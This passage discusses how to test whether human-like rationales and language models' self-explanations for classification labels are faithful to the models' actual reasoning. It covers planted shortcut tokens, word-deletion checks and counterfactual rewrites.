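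Testing on new reviews doesn't solve the problem, because high overlap there shows only that the extractor has learned what annotators generally mark. This is useful for directing a human reader to a passage, but it gives no information about a classifier that wasn't used to produce the highlight.

The strongest argument for training on rationales is that it may change the classifier itself. If a model used the words people marked on 80% of texts before training and on 95% afterwards, its plausible highlights would more often show the words it had used, and it would probably do better on texts that lack the shortcut it used to rely on. BERT's gain on unfamiliar argument topics is consistent with this. But the overlap between the highlights and the marked words would rise just as much if only the highlights had changed.

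A planted shortcut such as "zib" could distinguish between these possibilities. An extractor that had learned from human rationales would probably not mark it, even if the classifier relied on it. If rationale training had instead stopped the classifier from relying on the token, inserting it into a test review would no longer change the prediction.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

A self-explanation is a language model's own answer when asked which words led to its classification. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) point out that self-explanations are appealing in practice because they need no gradients or complicated attribution method. A user who can reach a model only through a chat window can still ask for one. Brandl and Eberle evaluate the plausibility of the chosen words separately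 from their faithfulness.

The two need separate tests because a model first generates a label, such as "positive", and then generates a list of words in reply to a further request. Nothing in this procedure ensures that the list reflects how the model arrived at the label. For a review ending in "7/10", a model could base its label mostly on the rating and then list "superb", because it has learned from human writing which reasons people usually give.

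*Mind the Gap* found that models' self-explanations largely agreed with human judgment (plausibility) but did not fully match the models' actual reasoning (faithfulness). It tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, some with objective labels and some with subjective ones.

Developers can't assume that a model's self-explanations will look more plausible to people than feature attributions. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which feature attributions were more faithful than prompted self-explanations and agreed better with human rationales. This is compatible with *Mind the Gap*, since self-explanations can agree well with people even when an attribution method agrees better.

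A user can check a self-explanation without access to the model's parameters. If the model's explanation is that "superb" led to its answer, the user can delete the word and ask for the label again in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer doesn't influence the new one. An unchanged label doesn't prove the explanation wrong, since another word in the text, such as "brilliant", may be enough to preserve it, and many chat services show only the label, not its probability. Over many texts, though, if the explanations are accurate, deleting the named words should change the label more often than deleting the same number of random words.

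*Mind the Gap* also studies counterfactual self-explanations, in which the model rewrites the text so that it would receive a different label. For the toy sentence, a model might replace "superb" with "dreadful". Anyone can check whether the label changes by submitting the new sentence. But a successful rewrite shows only that the change was enough to alter the label. A model that had relied on "7/10" might also change its answer after this replacement, and the user would wrongly conclude that "superb" had been the original reason.

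*Disagreeing Rationales* cites Orgad and colleagues' *Interpretability can be actionable* (2026) for the view that researchers should ask what people can do with an explanation, as well as how well it explains the model. For example, someone whose post a hate speech classifier has removed might want to know which words to change before posting it again. Researchers could test a self-explanation by changing the words it names and checking whether the classifier accepts the edited post. A list of insults could be convincing and still fail this test.

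Faithfulness is a stricter standard than sounding right, and some uses don't require it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites two studies which found that adding attribution-based explanations to the prompt can improve the answers of language models such as Mistral-7B. The added words could draw the model's attention to relevant evidence even if it had not relied on them before. But the person editing a removed post needs an explanation that is accurate about how this particular classifier will respond.
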